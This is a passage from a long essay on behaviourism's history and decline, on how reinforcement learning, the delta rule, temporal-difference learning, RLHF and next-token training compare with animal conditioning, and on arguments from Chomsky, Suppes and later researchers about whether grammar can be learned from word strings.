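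Chomsky also came to reject behaviourism less directly than the usual story suggests. According to Radick's *The Unmaking of a Modern Synthesis* (2016), he endorsed behaviourism in the mid-1950s and thought it compatible with his grammar. He turned against it between the summer of 1956 and the autumn of 1958, when he submitted his review of Skinner. Radick attributes the change largely to Chomsky's rivalry with Charles Hockett, a linguist who combined behaviourism with a statistical approach to grammar. The rivalry helps explain the timing of Chomsky's attack, but it doesn't show that his arguments were wrong.

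### Counting citations

Several researchers have tried to measure the change. In 1999 Robins, Gosling and Craik searched four leading journals for words and stems such as "reinforc", "conditioning" and "cognit". According to *Psychological Science at the Crossroads*, an American Scientist article that follows the same schools of psychology, cognitive psychology overtook behavioural psychology in the 1970s. In *The Rise and Fall of Behaviorism* (2020), Braat, Engelen and colleagues distrust such searches because many behaviourist articles use neither "reinforcement" nor "conditioning" in their titles, and an author who writes "cognitive" need not belong to the cognitive school.

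Braat and colleagues looked at which authors other psychologists cited together. They used 119,278 articles from 1920 to 1970 and mapped the 200 or so most-cited authors of each decade. If many articles cite both Hull and Spence, the software places the two close together, probably in the same cluster. This method doesn't require defining a behaviourist beforehand, although somebody still has to label the clusters.

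Behaviourists never made up more than 28 per cent of those authors. In every decade the largest cluster consisted mostly of people who measured intelligence and personality, and in the 1950s it contained 43 per cent. Even 28 per cent may be too high, because critics of Hull tend to be placed in his cluster. But words typical of behaviourist research became more common in titles until at least the 1950s, so behaviourists may have influenced what others studied more than the citations indicate.

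Braat and colleagues also found no fall before 1970. Engelen, Verhaegh and colleagues extended the work to 1990 in *A Bibliometric Analysis of the Cognitive Turn in Psychology*, using 332,498 articles. They drew maps of several sizes for each five-year period, and the figures below come from the maps of the 800 most-cited authors. Each figure is a cluster's share of the citations those authors received.

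| Period | Behaviourist cluster | Cognitive cluster |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1946–1950 | 14% | none |
| 1956–1960 | 26% | none |
| 1961–1965 | 22% | 18% |
| 1971–1975 | about 21% | 26% |
| 1986–1990 | 5% | 28% |

Behaviourism's dip in the early 1960s is partly due to future cognitive psychologists no longer being grouped in the behaviourist cluster. Both schools flourished for about a decade afterwards, and cognitive psychology gained ground mainly from psychoanalysis and mental testing. Behaviourism declined steeply in the late 1970s and the 1980s, though somewhat less so on the largest maps, which include many less-cited authors.

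Engelen and colleagues still call the change "swift and profound" as a sociological matter. But the dates fit badly with the story that a few experiments and one book review refuted behaviourism around 1960. Citations also can't show why people left behaviourism, and both studies count only references in journal articles.

### What survived

Behaviour analysis, the research tradition that descends from Skinner, survived its decline in mainstream psychology. Roediger reported that its main association had more than 4,200 members in 2003, or about 12,000 including affiliates abroad. Practitioners used its methods to treat phobias, teach autistic children and train animals. A sceptic about the cognitive revolution pointed out in The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, that radical behaviourism has grown since the 1950s, though in relative isolation, with few citations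 between it and the rest of psychology. Animal learning research continued too, and Rescorla was among the most-cited authors in the behaviourist cluster of the late 1980s.

Roediger suggests that behaviourism won, in the sense that every experimental psychologist studies behaviour. Even cognitive psychologists measure button presses, recalled words and confidence ratings, all of which other people can check. They therefore follow Watson's rule of evidence, but hardly Skinner's view of explanation, because they use these measurements to test claims about attention or memory. Physicists likewise read meters to learn about what the meters measure, and Miller quotes Chomsky's remark that defining psychology as the science of behaviour is like defining physics as the science of meter reading.

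### Why behaviourism declined

The critics' second premise is that behaviourism failed as a science of mind because it had no theory of internal structure. On one reading, this is true almost by definition. If a science of mind must explain how inner processes produce behaviour, a school that declines to look for those processes cannot succeed. But on that reading, the history of behaviourism is not evidence for anything, since anyone could have predicted the failure in 1913, when the school began.

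The premise doesn't easily explain why behaviourism lost ground. Hull's followers had a theory full of inner variables, yet their programme has largely disappeared, while Skinner's followers refused to have such a theory and still hold conferences. Roediger offers other explanations. Behaviourists' experiments had become more intricate while yielding smaller gains, and Hull's theory kept acquiring new parameters. Cognitive psychology attracted graduate students because it was new and exciting, without anyone having to prove behaviourism wrong. The Brelands' failures with pigs and raccoons don't clearly support the premise either. The Brelands needed to know how each species gets its food, and they could not have learned that from a program like the Logic Theorist.

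The premise is more plausible for tasks in which much happens between the question and the answer. An observer who sees only that a student proved a theorem can't tell which rules the student tried and abandoned, and Skinner's list of outside conditions has no natural place for them. Newell and colleagues suspected that behaviourists had preferred to picture the brain as a passive switchboard because they feared letting in mysterious vital forces. The computer removed that fear because it was plainly a machine, yet could store a strategy and pursue a goal. The lack of an inner theory was probably a serious handicap in explaining problem solving. It is much harder to call it a handicap in the study of conditioning, where the behaviourist tradition went on producing better theories after the supposed revolution.

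## Whether training a neural network is conditioning

Critics who compare training a network to conditioning a rat have some historical support, because machine learning adopted some theories of conditioning. Reinforcement learning descends partly from experiments on animals, and the equation that Rescorla and Wagner wrote to describe fear conditioning in rats can also train a simple network. But language models do most of their learning in a different way, and similar training methods need not produce similar results.

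### From Thorndike to Sutton and Barto

Thorndike's 1911 statement of the law of effect also covers discomfort, which weakens the bond between a situation and a response. Barto (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning*, calls the law the basic principle of the field and traces attempts to build it into a machine to 1948, when Alan Turing sketched a "pleasure-pain system". If Turing's machine had no settled action for a situation, it would pick one at random and record it provisionally. A pain signal would cancel the provisional entries, and a pleasure signal would make them permanent.

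Turing did little with the idea. In 1954 Belmont Farley and Wesley Clark simulated trial-and-error learning in a neural network on a digital computer, and Marvin Minsky described an analogue machine of the same kind in his doctoral thesis at Princeton. Minsky called its components SNARCs (Stochastic Neural-Analog Reinforcement Calculators) and meant them to resemble the modifiable connections between brain cells. In 1961 he named the credit-assignment problem, which any such machine faces. Someone who wins a board game after forty moves, for example, knows that some of the moves were good but not which ones.

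This line of research then nearly died out. According to Barto, many researchers thought they were studying trial and error when they were studying error correction, in which the learner compares its output with a right answer. Harry Klopf, a physiologist working for the US Air Force, revived the research in the 1970s by proposing that every neuron is a hedonist that seeks its own equivalent of pleasure and avoids its own equivalent of pain. Barto joined a project at the University of Massachusetts to find out whether Klopf's idea was new and worth pursuing. He and his student Richard Sutton read the old theories of animal learning, and in 1981 they published a model of Pavlovian conditioning.

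Harvard fairly presents the Skinner box as the prehistory of reinforcement learning, but engineers reached some of the same ideas without it. Sutton (1988) identifies the earliest and best-known use of his method in a draughts program that Arthur Samuel wrote in the 1950s, and Samuel made no reference to animal learning. The method also turned out to be closely related to dynamic programming, which the mathematician Richard Bellman had developed for control problems.

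### The delta rule

The best example of this is the delta rule, which the engineers Bernard Widrow and Ted Hoff published in 1960. It trains a network with a single layer. The output y is the sum of the inputs x, each multiplied by its weight w:

y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

If the right answer is t, the error is t − y, and training should make the squared error, ½(t − y)², as small as possible. Raising the weight wᵢ slightly raises y by xᵢ times as much, so it changes the squared error at a rate of −(t − y)xᵢ. To reduce the error, the program moves each weight a small step in the opposite direction:

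Δwᵢ = η(t − y)xᵢ

Here η sets the size of the step. Repeatedly moving the weights in whichever direction reduces the error is called gradient descent.

If each input stands for a cue, with a value of 1 when the cue is present and 0 when it is absent, the output y is the total strength of the cues that are present, which Rescorla and Wagner wrote as ΣV. With λ for the right answer and αβ for the step size, the delta rule becomes their equation, ΔV = αβ(λ − ΣV). A single-layer network should therefore show blocking too, learning almost nothing about a light if a noise already predicts the outcome.

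The delta rule is slightly more general, because its inputs can take any value. A light at half brightness (x = 0.5) would gain half as much strength from the same error as a light at full brightness. Rescorla and Wagner, however, let the speed of learning differ between cues. In 1988, Rescorla called the two rules "virtually identical" (quoted in Rothschild 2026, *The New Associationism*). Widrow and Hoff published twelve years before Rescorla and Wagner, so they cannot have borrowed the rule. It seems more likely that the rules match because adjusting weights in proportion to a shared error is a good way to predict something from several cues.

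### Temporal-difference learning and dopamine

The Rescorla-Wagner equation treats a whole trial as a single event, which makes one of Pavlov's own results hard to explain. His assistant first taught a dog to salivate to a metronome that came before food, then showed it a black square followed by the metronome, without any food. After ten such pairings, the dog salivated at the square. According to the equation, the dog should have formed no positive association with the square, since no food followed.

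Sutton and Barto's solution was to let a learner's later prediction correct its earlier one. At each moment the learner has an estimate V of the reward still to come. The temporal-difference error is

δ = r + γV(next) − V(now)

where r is any reward that has just arrived and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes distant rewards count for less. The learner then changes V(now) by αδ, with α as the step size. When the metronome follows the square, r is 0 but V(next) is high, so the error is positive and the square gains value.

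For example, suppose that a light comes on at unpredictable times, a click follows, and then food worth 1 arrives. Let γ be 1 and α be 0.5, with every estimate starting at 0. On the first trial, only the food produces an error, which raises the value of the click to 0.5. On the second trial, the click's new value produces an error of 0.5 when the click sounds, and this raises the value of the light to 0.25. The table shows how the errors change from there.

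| Trial | Error when the light comes on | Error at the click | Error at the food |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.125 |
| After many trials | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The surprise moves backwards in time until only the light produces it. In the late 1980s and 1990s, the neuroscientist Wolfram Schultz and his colleagues found much the same pattern in brain cells that release dopamine. The cells fired in a burst when an animal got an unexpected reward. As the animal learned that a cue came before the reward, the burst moved to the cue and the response to the reward shrank. Barto reports almost universal agreement that these bursts convey errors in predicting reward. He is a little more cautious about whether they are temporal-difference errors in particular.

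Sutton and Barto had developed the algorithm years earlier, without knowing anything about dopamine. This counts against the view that research on conditioning taught psychologists nothing about the inside of the animal. It also counts against Skinner's view that there was no need for an inner apparatus, because the cells appear to signal a difference between expectations. But the algorithm describes only how the estimates change, not how the brain represents a light or a click.

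### Choosing between two levers

The temporal-difference rule is about what a learner expects. Skinner cared about what the animal does, and for that the nearest counterpart in machine learning is a policy-gradient method, which directly adjusts the probability of each action. Consider a learner with a left and a right lever. It has a preference H for each, and converts the preferences into probabilities:

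P(right) = e^H(right) / (e^H(left) + e^H(right))

Both preferences start at 0, so the learner presses each lever half the time. After each press, the preferences change as follows:

- for the lever it pressed, ΔH = α(R − R̄)(1 − P)
- for the other lever, ΔH = −α(R − R̄)P

R is the reward, R̄ is the average reward so far, and P is the probability of pressing a given lever. Suppose α is 0.4, R̄ is 0.5, and the learner presses the right lever and gets a reward of 1. The preference for the right lever rises by 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.1, and the preference for the left lever falls by 0.1. The probability of pressing the right lever rises from 50 to about 55 per cent.

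Next, the learner presses left and gets nothing. If we keep the average at 0.5 for simplicity, R − R̄ is −0.5. The preference for left falls by about 0.11, the preference for right rises by the same amount, and the probability of pressing right reaches 60 per cent.

On average, these steps follow the slope (the gradient) of the expected reward. If the right lever always gives a reward of 1 and the left always gives 0, the expected reward is P(right). When P(right) is 50 per cent, it rises at a rate of 0.25 per unit of H(right), and multiplying this slope by 0.4 gives the same step of 0.1.

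Reinforcement learning is mathematically close to the law of effect. The learner can find the correct lever only by pressing, because the feedback scores each press without showing which lever would have been better. Barto compares this to natural selection, which also generates alternatives and keeps those that do well, whereas error correction works by instruction.

### From levers to human ratings

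Developers use the same principle to train chatbots on people's judgements. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect people's preferences between answers and train a separate network, the reward model, to predict those preferences. Finally, the reward model scores the language model's answers, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely.

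The same rule applies when the choices are whole answers instead of levers. Suppose answers to a question score 1 on average and one of them scores 2. Its score minus the average, R − R̄, is 1, so the update makes each word of that answer more likely in its context. The score only approximates what people want, so developers usually also limit how far training can move the model from its starting point.

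This training method fits the Skinner box analogy best, but it comes late in a language model's training. Lambert gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B, which had only been trained to continue text. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", it produced George W. Bush's name, followed by text about the governor of Florida and fragments of web pages. Tülu 3 405B, which has had the later training, gives Bush's name and the dates of his presidency, then stops. Both models had learned the fact, and the later training mostly changed how the model used it.

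Lambert rejects the stronger view that later training affects only style. Reinforcement learning on mathematics problems can get a model to write out long chains of reasoning, and its scores on other reasoning tests then rise too. But the reward acts on a network that already writes fluent prose.

### Predicting the next word

Training a network to predict the next token uses the same two formulas as the levers, with the word in the text in place of the lever pressed and with R − R̄ fixed at 1. Suppose the text so far is "The rat pressed the", the network gives "lever" a probability of 0.2, "button" 0.5 and "pedal" 0.3, and the next word in the text is "lever". With a step size of 1, training raises the score of "lever" by 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 and lowers the scores of "button" by 0.5 and "pedal" by 0.3.

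Operant conditioning and next-token training differ in where the information comes from. A rat has to press a lever before anything happens to it, and what happens depends on which lever it pressed. In next-token training, the network doesn't have to produce a word. The text supplies the next word, so the weight update is the same whichever word the network would have chosen. There is therefore no operant in Skinner's sense, and no consequence that could reinforce one. Rothschild compares this kind of training to Pavlov's conditioning, in which the animal learns what follows what.

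Text also provides far more guidance than a reward, because a 500-token passage supplies the correct next token at nearly every position, while a 500-token answer may get only a single score.

### Credit inside the network

A single layer cannot learn everything an animal might need to learn. Suppose food follows a light and also follows a tone, but never follows the two together. The light and the tone each need a strength of 1, so together they predict 2, when the right answer is 0. The Rescorla-Wagner equation gives the right answer if the combination counts as a third cue with a strength of −2, but the theorist has to add that cue by hand.

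A network with a hidden layer, a layer of units between input and output, can develop such a detector during training. For this it needs backpropagation, a method of working out how much each internal weight contributed to the error. Take a chain in which an input of 1 passes through a weight of 0.5 to a hidden unit, and from there through a weight of 2 to the output. The output is 1. If the right answer is 0, the error is −1, and with a step size of 0.1 the weights change as follows:

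- the outer weight changes by 0.1 × (−1) × 0.5 = −0.05
- the inner weight changes by 0.1 × (−1) × 2 × 1 = −0.2

The factor of 2 in the second line is the outer weight. The program passes the error back through that connection to calculate how much the inner weight contributed to it. The output falls from 1 to 0.3 × 1.95, or about 0.59. In a real network, each hidden unit also applies a nonlinear function to its signal, which adds another factor, and the same calculation runs through many layers and billions of weights.

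An experimenter with a Skinner box rewards the whole rat and does not control whatever assigns credit among its brain cells. A training program, by contrast, uses every connection in the network to calculate the next adjustment. This difference between training and conditioning does not refute the critics' third premise, because the program can calculate that an inner weight should fall by 0.2 without anyone knowing what the hidden unit responds to.

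People also choose the network's architecture (how its units are connected), which affects what it can learn. Convolutional networks, which process images, have to treat every small patch of a picture in the same way. Rothschild argues that networks can feasibly learn to recognise objects only with a structure of this kind. Garcia and Koelling's rats likewise came to the experiment ready to associate illness with taste, though the experimenters did not have to design this tendency.

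### A modest associationism

Rothschild mainly asks what would follow if today's AI systems turned out to be useful models of how people learn. He answers that this would support only a modest form of associationism.

His case rests on how widely one method works. Gradient descent on errors trains networks that recognise pictures, write text and play games. Thorndike and Skinner both hoped for a few laws of learning that would hold everywhere. Other theories can also claim uniformity, but in a weaker sense. A Bayesian theory, for example, holds that all learning is a matter of revising probabilities in the light of evidence, but somebody has to specify the possible hypotheses and their initial probabilities for each new subject.

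On this account, much of the progress in AI came from finding ways to turn difficult problems into ones with right answers. To train an image generator, for example, engineers add a known amount of random noise to a photograph and train the network to predict the noise. The trained network can then start from pure noise and remove it step by step to produce a new picture. In chess, the only reward may be a win after a long game, so temporal-difference methods train the network to predict how promising each position is.

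Rothschild thinks that these successes have nearly demolished an old objection. In 2002 the philosopher Peter Carruthers could still write that there were principled reasons why networks of this type could not explain structured thinking or learning from a single example. That claim is no longer plausible, but showing that associative learning *could* produce such abilities does not show that it does so in people.

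He also limits his claim. Gradual error correction produces the network, but the way the finished network works through a long problem looks much more like reasoning than conditioning. The architectures go well beyond anything twentieth-century associationists imagined. The success of AI also does not show that the mind starts as a blank slate, because a shared learning rule is compatible with inborn biases about number, space or other agents.

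Sutton disagrees with part of this. On a podcast in September 2025 he said that "Supervised learning is not something that happens in nature". Supervised learning means learning from examples labelled with the right answers, and he pointed out that squirrels do not go to school. Rothschild accepts that animals do not get literal labels, but replies that they can make their own. An animal's next experience can serve as the right answer for the prediction it has just made, and the dopamine findings suggest that brains do something similar with reward.

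This is a good reply for prediction, and Barto describes the simplest temporal-difference algorithms as unusual forms of supervised learning. It is less convincing for action. In the two-lever example, the learner gets only a reward, never a right answer to compare its choice with. Some of the unity that Rothschild finds comes from his broad definition of supervised learning as learning driven by evaluative feedback, whereas Barto uses evaluation to distinguish reinforcement learning from supervised learning.

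### Claims that language models vindicate Skinner

Some behaviourists go further. The preprint *Do Large Language Models Vindicate Skinner's Approach to Language?* argues that chatbots undermine Chomsky's framework, which relies on innate principles of grammar, by showing that language can come from experience and that reinforcement is crucial to learning it. A blog of ABAI, an association of behaviour analysts, recommends an essay in *AI & Society* in which Mehdi Bugallo calls behaviourism "the framework that enables comprehension of the new AIs". The blog adds that operant learning inspired the programming behind autonomous AI.

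The claim about experience is stronger, and it depends on what the models learn about grammar. The claim about reinforcement is hard to reconcile with how developers train the models. Llama 3.1, for example, wrote grammatical English before anyone rewarded its answers. A behaviourist could reply that every correction during next-token prediction counts as reinforcement, but would then have to abandon Skinner's definition of reinforcement as a consequence of something the organism has done.

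A more interesting defence starts from radical behaviourism, which can treat activity in a network's hidden layers the way Skinner treated thoughts, as covert behaviour that training has shaped. On this view, a model's training history and current prompt explain what it does, and nobody needs to decipher its weights. Defenders point out that Mendel worked out the laws of heredity without knowing about DNA. But Mendel explained the ratios among his pea plants by hidden factors that each plant inherits from its parents, so he is a better precedent for Hull, who inferred inner variables from outward results, than for Skinner.

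### Whether AI inherited behaviourism's limits

Eponon, Batyrshin and colleagues (2026), in *How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence*, accept that AI methods resemble psychological theories of learning and regard the resemblance as the problem. They argue that each branch of AI inherited the weakness of a school of psychology. Reinforcement learning inherited its neglect of internal structure from behaviourism, and deep learning, the training of many-layered networks, inherited its obscure internal representations from cognitive psychology. As a result, they claim, nothing in the design of these systems guarantees that they can recombine what they know. A person who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John, but it is possible to build a network that can represent only the first.

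Some of the evidence from Eponon and colleagues comes from earlier models, which failed at tasks such as chaining two primary-school sums together. Newer models do far better. The argument about guarantees does not depend on those failures, but it comes from the philosopher Kenneth Aizawa, who showed that it applies equally to machines that manipulate symbols by rules. A programmer can set up such a machine so that it can write "John loves Mary" but not "Mary loves John". If behaviourism's rivals have the same weakness, behaviourism is unlikely to be the cause.

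The charge against reinforcement learning is also too broad. It fits methods that store only how good each action has been, but other methods learn a model of where each action leads and use it to plan, as Tolman thought his rats did. In 1981 the psychologists Adams and Dickinson trained rats to press a lever for sugar pellets, then took the lever away and made the rats ill after they had eaten free pellets. When the lever was returned but no longer delivered pellets, these rats pressed it less than others from the start, although pressing had never made them ill. A stored value for pressing would not have changed in the meantime, whereas a planner can work out that the lever leads to pellets and that pellets are now bad. In a later experiment, rats that had been rewarded for 500 presses instead of 100 went on pressing regardless, as if from habit. Researchers in reinforcement learning have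 algorithms for both patterns.

Eponon and colleagues write that the internal state of a reinforcement learner does not represent knowledge in any structured sense, since it is only a set of parameters that training has tuned to give the right outputs. Like many uses of the Skinner box analogy, this conflates the claim that the trained system has no rich internal structure with the claim that its makers have no theory of that structure.

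Whether a learner has complex internal structure is a separate question from whether its trainer has a theory of that structure. In 1961 Donald Michie described a machine that learned noughts and crosses from reward and punishment. It had a matchbox for every position, with beads in a different colour for each possible move. The operator drew a bead at random to choose the move, and after the game added beads to the boxes used or took some away, depending on the result. The machine's only internal state was the number of beads of each colour in each box, and Michie knew exactly how it worked. Skinner offered no theory of what was inside his rats, but they had a hippocampus with cells that fire when the rat is in particular places.

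The critics' third premise needs only the claim about the makers, which is roughly right for most large networks. But the network may still contain something worth explaining. Eponon and colleagues themselves grant that researchers have found interpretable circuits inside trained networks, which would be impossible if tuning parameters to give the right outputs left no structure behind.

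## Whether grammar can be learned from strings of words

Language models learn to write grammatical English by predicting the next token. In the 1950s and 1960s, several linguists and psychologists argued that no learner of roughly this kind could master a grammar. Some of their arguments were mathematical proofs that still hold, but each proof depends on assumptions about the learner that a modern network may not satisfy.

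### Lashley and the order of words

On the simplest associationist account, a sentence is a chain in which saying each word triggers the next. Lashley objected in a 1951 paper that people often act too fast for this kind of chaining. *Comparative psychology of serially organized behavior* explains that a typist's or musician's movements can follow each other more quickly than feedback from one could trigger the next.

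Lashley also pointed out that almost any word can follow a given word. One of his example sentences contains the sound "right" six times, in four spellings, and a different word follows it each time, so a link from that sound to a particular next word could not produce the sentence. He concluded that speakers have some plan of the whole sentence before they begin.

Lashley took his examples from human behaviour, so his critique of simple chaining had less influence on research with animals. In later experiments, subjects had to respond to seven items in a fixed order and were rewarded only after the last one, so guessing would succeed once in 5,040 attempts. *Simplicity From Complexity in Vertebrate Behavior* concludes that Lashley was right to reject simple chaining, and that pigeons, mice and rats also learn sequences as groups within groups.

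However, a defender of chains can repair the theory by making the trigger the last few words instead of only the last one. Then "on my right" and "a religious rite" can lead to different continuations. Researchers who study how people remember lists also still consider chaining a possible explanation. *Order and Association Memory* finds mixed evidence both for chaining and for its main rival, in which people store the position of each item. Lashley's examples rule out a chain of single words, but they don't rule out a learner that can use everything it has heard so far, which would take a stronger argument.

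### Chomsky's proof

Chomsky's *Three Models for the Description of Language* (1956) showed that no finite automaton can generate all the sentences of English and only those. A finite automaton is always in one of a limited number of internal states and moves from one to another as it reads each symbol. A coin-operated turnstile is a simple example, since a coin unlocks it and a push locks it again. Chomsky's argument applies to any device with a fixed amount of memory, because such a device has only a limited number of states.

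The difficulty comes from sentences like this one:

*If either the rat that the cats chase is hungry or the lamp is lit, then the lever will move.*

Here "if" needs a later "then", "either" needs an "or", and the singular "rat" needs "is", even though the plural "cats" is closer to the verb. The last pair to open is the first to close. A device that reads from left to right has to keep track of every open pair, and English grammar doesn't limit how many there can be.

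The proof is easier to follow in an artificial language whose sentences consist of a string of a's and b's followed by the same string backwards, such as "abba". There are sixteen possible first halves of four letters. An automaton with ten states can't be in a different state after each of them, so at least two first halves must leave it in the same state. Suppose these are "abab" and "abba". From then on the automaton has to treat them alike. If it correctly accepts "abab" followed by "baba", it also wrongly accepts "abba" followed by "baba". An automaton with more states fails in the same way on longer strings, since there are 1,024 possible first halves of ten letters.

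This assumes that sentences can nest to any depth. People lose track after two or three levels, and an automaton with enough states can handle three. Chomsky attributed the limit to memory, not to the language, much as someone who knows how to multiply may still be unable to multiply twenty-digit numbers in their head. Someone who rejects that distinction can also reject the conclusion that speakers must be more than finite automata. But in the mirror-image language, each extra letter in the first half doubles the number of strings the automaton has to tell apart, although the rule stays the same. An automaton for shallow sentences would therefore be large, and it would need separate states for each depth instead of one rule for all of them.

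In 1963, Miller and Chomsky argued that a child would not have time to learn such a device. In one of their examples, "The people who called and wanted to rent your house… are from California", the subject is the second word and its verb is the seventeenth. A learner that predicts each word from the ones before it has to look back fifteen words to get "are" right. With only four options at each step, fifteen steps give 4¹⁵, or about a billion, combinations. Miller and Chomsky thought nobody could seriously propose that a child learns a billion parameters in a childhood of a hundred million seconds.

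Their count assumes that the learner needs a separate number for each sequence and learns the numbers more or less one at a time. In a neural network, by contrast, many sequences share the same weights, and one training step can change nearly all of them. Networks with more than a billion parameters are now common, so the number of parameters is no longer an obstacle in itself, although the amount of text these networks need may be.

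### Suppes's theorem

Behaviourists also had a mathematical reply. Patrick Suppes, a philosopher at Stanford, complained that linguists had offered neither theorems nor data to show that conditioning was inadequate. His *Stimulus-Response Theory of Finite Automata* (1969) proved that for any finite automaton whose states can all be reached, there is a stimulus-response learner that comes to have the same structure, state for state, after enough training.

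His simplest example is a rat in a maze with a black or a white card at every junction. If the card is black, the experimenter rewards the rat for repeating its previous turn, and if it is white, for turning the other way. The card alone can't be the stimulus, because black sometimes calls for left and sometimes for right, and each lesson would undo the one before. Suppes's solution was to treat the previous turn and the card together as one stimulus. There are then four stimuli, each with a single correct response:

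| Previous turn | Card | Rewarded turn |
|---|---|---|
| Left | Black | Left |
| Left | White | Right |
| Right | Black | Right |
| Right | White | Left |

A rat that has learned this table is a two-state automaton whose state is the turn it has just made. Suppes's colleagues disagreed about whether a rat could learn it. Two of them, Phoebe Diebold and Ebbe Ebbesen, trained two pigeons to behave like two-state automata, with an error rate under 1 per cent over several hundred responses. They gave each bird an external signal of its previous response, so it had less to remember.

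The proof works by counting the pairs the animal has learned. Whenever an unlearned pair comes up, the animal has some fixed chance of linking it to the rewarded response. The link stays because the experimenter never rewards any other response to that pair. Every pair keeps coming up until the animal has learned it, since each card has some chance of appearing on every trial and the animal has some chance of guessing each response. The number of learned pairs can therefore only rise, and the probability that the animal has learned them all approaches one.

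The theorem is consistent with Chomsky's. Chomsky had shown that finite automata are too weak for English with unlimited nesting, and Suppes showed that conditioning can produce any finite automaton. Suppes said he was not describing how children learn. He wanted to refute the claim that conditioning could not, even in principle, account for any essential part of language learning, and the theorem is enough to do that.

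Suppes's theorem also does not answer the objection about time. An automaton with a thousand states and a vocabulary of a thousand words has a million pairs of state and word, and in Suppes's model learning one pair does not help with learning any other. The theorem guarantees success only in the limit and puts no bound on how long learning takes, so it does not show that a child could learn a grammar within childhood.

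Suppes had a good example from arithmetic of how an internal state can be identified with a response. A child who adds two numbers column by column needs only two states, one for having a digit to carry and one for not having it. Teachers usually have beginners say the carry aloud, so the state is a response at first. The two-state model also predicts errors. If a child writes a wrong digit 5 per cent of the time and forgets a carry 10 per cent of the time, the chance of getting 47 + 15 right is about 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.9, or 81 per cent.

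When the computer scientist Michael Arbib criticised the theorem, Suppes (1969) replied in *Stimulus-Response Theory of Automata and TOTE Hierarchies* that neither Arbib nor anyone else had defined a workable alternative. But Suppes (1975) himself later identified a serious limitation in *From Behaviorism to Neobehaviorism*: his proof relied on showing the learner the correct response after every mistake. The theorem covered a child who adds 7 and 5 wrongly and is told that the answer is 12, but not one who is told only that the answer was wrong. Much natural learning is more like the second case.

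With his former student William Rottmayer, Suppes extended the result to learners that find out only whether their final answer was right. Such a learner makes a series of internal responses that nobody observes or rewards individually. It can still become behaviourally equivalent to the automaton, which means it gives the same outputs for every possible sequence of inputs, but its internal steps need not correspond to the automaton's states. Suppes thought it would not be difficult to extend the approach from finite automata to everything a computer can compute.

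This takes conditioning well past the limit in Chomsky's proof, but it gives the learner a good deal of unobservable structure, which Skinner would not have accepted. Suppes therefore called the position neobehaviourism. Next-token prediction is closer to his original theorem, at least in its feedback, because the text always supplies the correct word to the network.

### An objection to observable terms

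In 1968, Thomas Bever, Jerry Fodor and Merrill Garrett argued that associationism is formally limited by a rule they called the terminal meta-postulate. According to the summary in Downes (2009), *TNP 7. Associationism*, the rule allows associationists to state their principles only in terms that also describe the behaviour itself. If the behaviour is a string of words, an association can link words to words but not to anything more abstract.

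A compact grammar for the mirror-image language needs little more than the rule that X can become aXa or bXb, where X stands for any smaller mirror-image string. X never appears in a finished sentence, so if associations can link only the a's and b's, they cannot express the rule. The same problem arises with noun phrases in English, because a speaker hears "the rat" and "the old lamp in the corner" but never hears the category they both belong to.

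Downes accepts that the argument is valid but denies that associative learning cannot produce abstract categories. A network unit that responds to what several experiences have in common and ignores the rest already functions partly as a category. It may also respond weakly to a poor example, just as people are slow to count a penguin as a bird.

The objection works against the 1969 theorem, in which every stimulus and response is observable. It does not apply to the version with unobserved internal responses, or to a network with hidden layers, whose units correspond to neither the input nor the output words. Bever, Fodor and Garrett therefore had a good argument against a behaviourism limited to observable terms, but not against learning by association in general.

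### Language models enter the dispute

Steven Piantadosi, a psychologist at Berkeley, argued in 2023 that language models refute Chomsky's approach to language. The models produce fluent sentences, including ones with nested clauses, although nobody has given them principles of grammar. He reasoned that if a network can learn this much from text, the claim that grammar can't be learned without innate principles is wrong. He also proposed that the models themselves are theories of language, and unusually precise ones, since they assign a probability to any sentence. He acknowledged that they are trained on far more words than a child hears.

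The models undermine the expectation, based on Chomsky's 1956 proof, that statistics over strings will be useless for learning grammar, but they do not refute the proof itself. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019 and researchers still use in many experiments, predicts each token from at most 1,024 earlier ones. It therefore belongs to the class of device that Chomsky ruled out, and some sentences are too long for it to handle, as some are for people.

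In *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, the linguists Richard Futrell and Kyle Mahowald (2026) use the term "String Statistics Strawman" for the mistake of dismissing language models because, like the simple word-chain models before them, they are statistical models that learn from strings. The older models counted word sequences, but a neural network can learn something more general that happens to be useful for predicting words.

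Chomsky had a different objection, which concedes that the models learn English. In a 2023 newspaper essay, he, Ian Roberts and Jeffrey Watumull wrote that such programs learn "humanly possible and humanly impossible languages with equal facility" (quoted in *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language*, 2025). As evidence, they linked to a 2020 study of earlier networks by Jeff Mitchell and Jeffrey Bowers. If a learner picks up any pattern equally well, its success with English cannot explain why human languages have some patterns and not others. Chomsky had long held that innate principles explain this.

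An impossible language is one that the human language faculty could not acquire. *No Such Thing as a General Learner* (2024) quotes a definition from the neuroscientist Andrea Moro, in which the rules of such a language depend rigidly on a word's position in the sequence. For example, a rule might place "not" after the third word of every sentence. The rules of human languages refer instead to phrases, which can be any length.

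There is some evidence that people find it hard to learn rules that ignore phrase structure. In 1993, Neil Smith and colleagues taught Christopher, a man with an exceptional gift for languages, Berber, a North African language, and Epun, a language they had invented with rules thought impossible in a human language. Neither Christopher nor the comparison group could learn the Epun rules that ignored phrase structure. According to *Large language models are not about natural language* (2025), brain-imaging studies found that rules of this kind also had a distinctive effect on a network around Broca's area, a region involved in language. These small studies tested only a handful of invented rules, so they do not establish exactly which rules people can learn.

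### Experiments with impossible languages

Kallini and colleagues (2024), a team that included Futrell and Mahowald, tested the claim directly in *Mission*. They altered ordinary English text in various systematic ways and trained a separate GPT-2 model from scratch on each version. Some of the altered languages reordered the words of each sentence. One moved all the even-numbered words ahead of the odd-numbered ones or the reverse, another used a fixed rearrangement for each sentence length, and a third shuffled the words at random. Others reversed the text. In others, a marker showed whether the verb was singular or plural, but it came four words after the verb instead of next to it.

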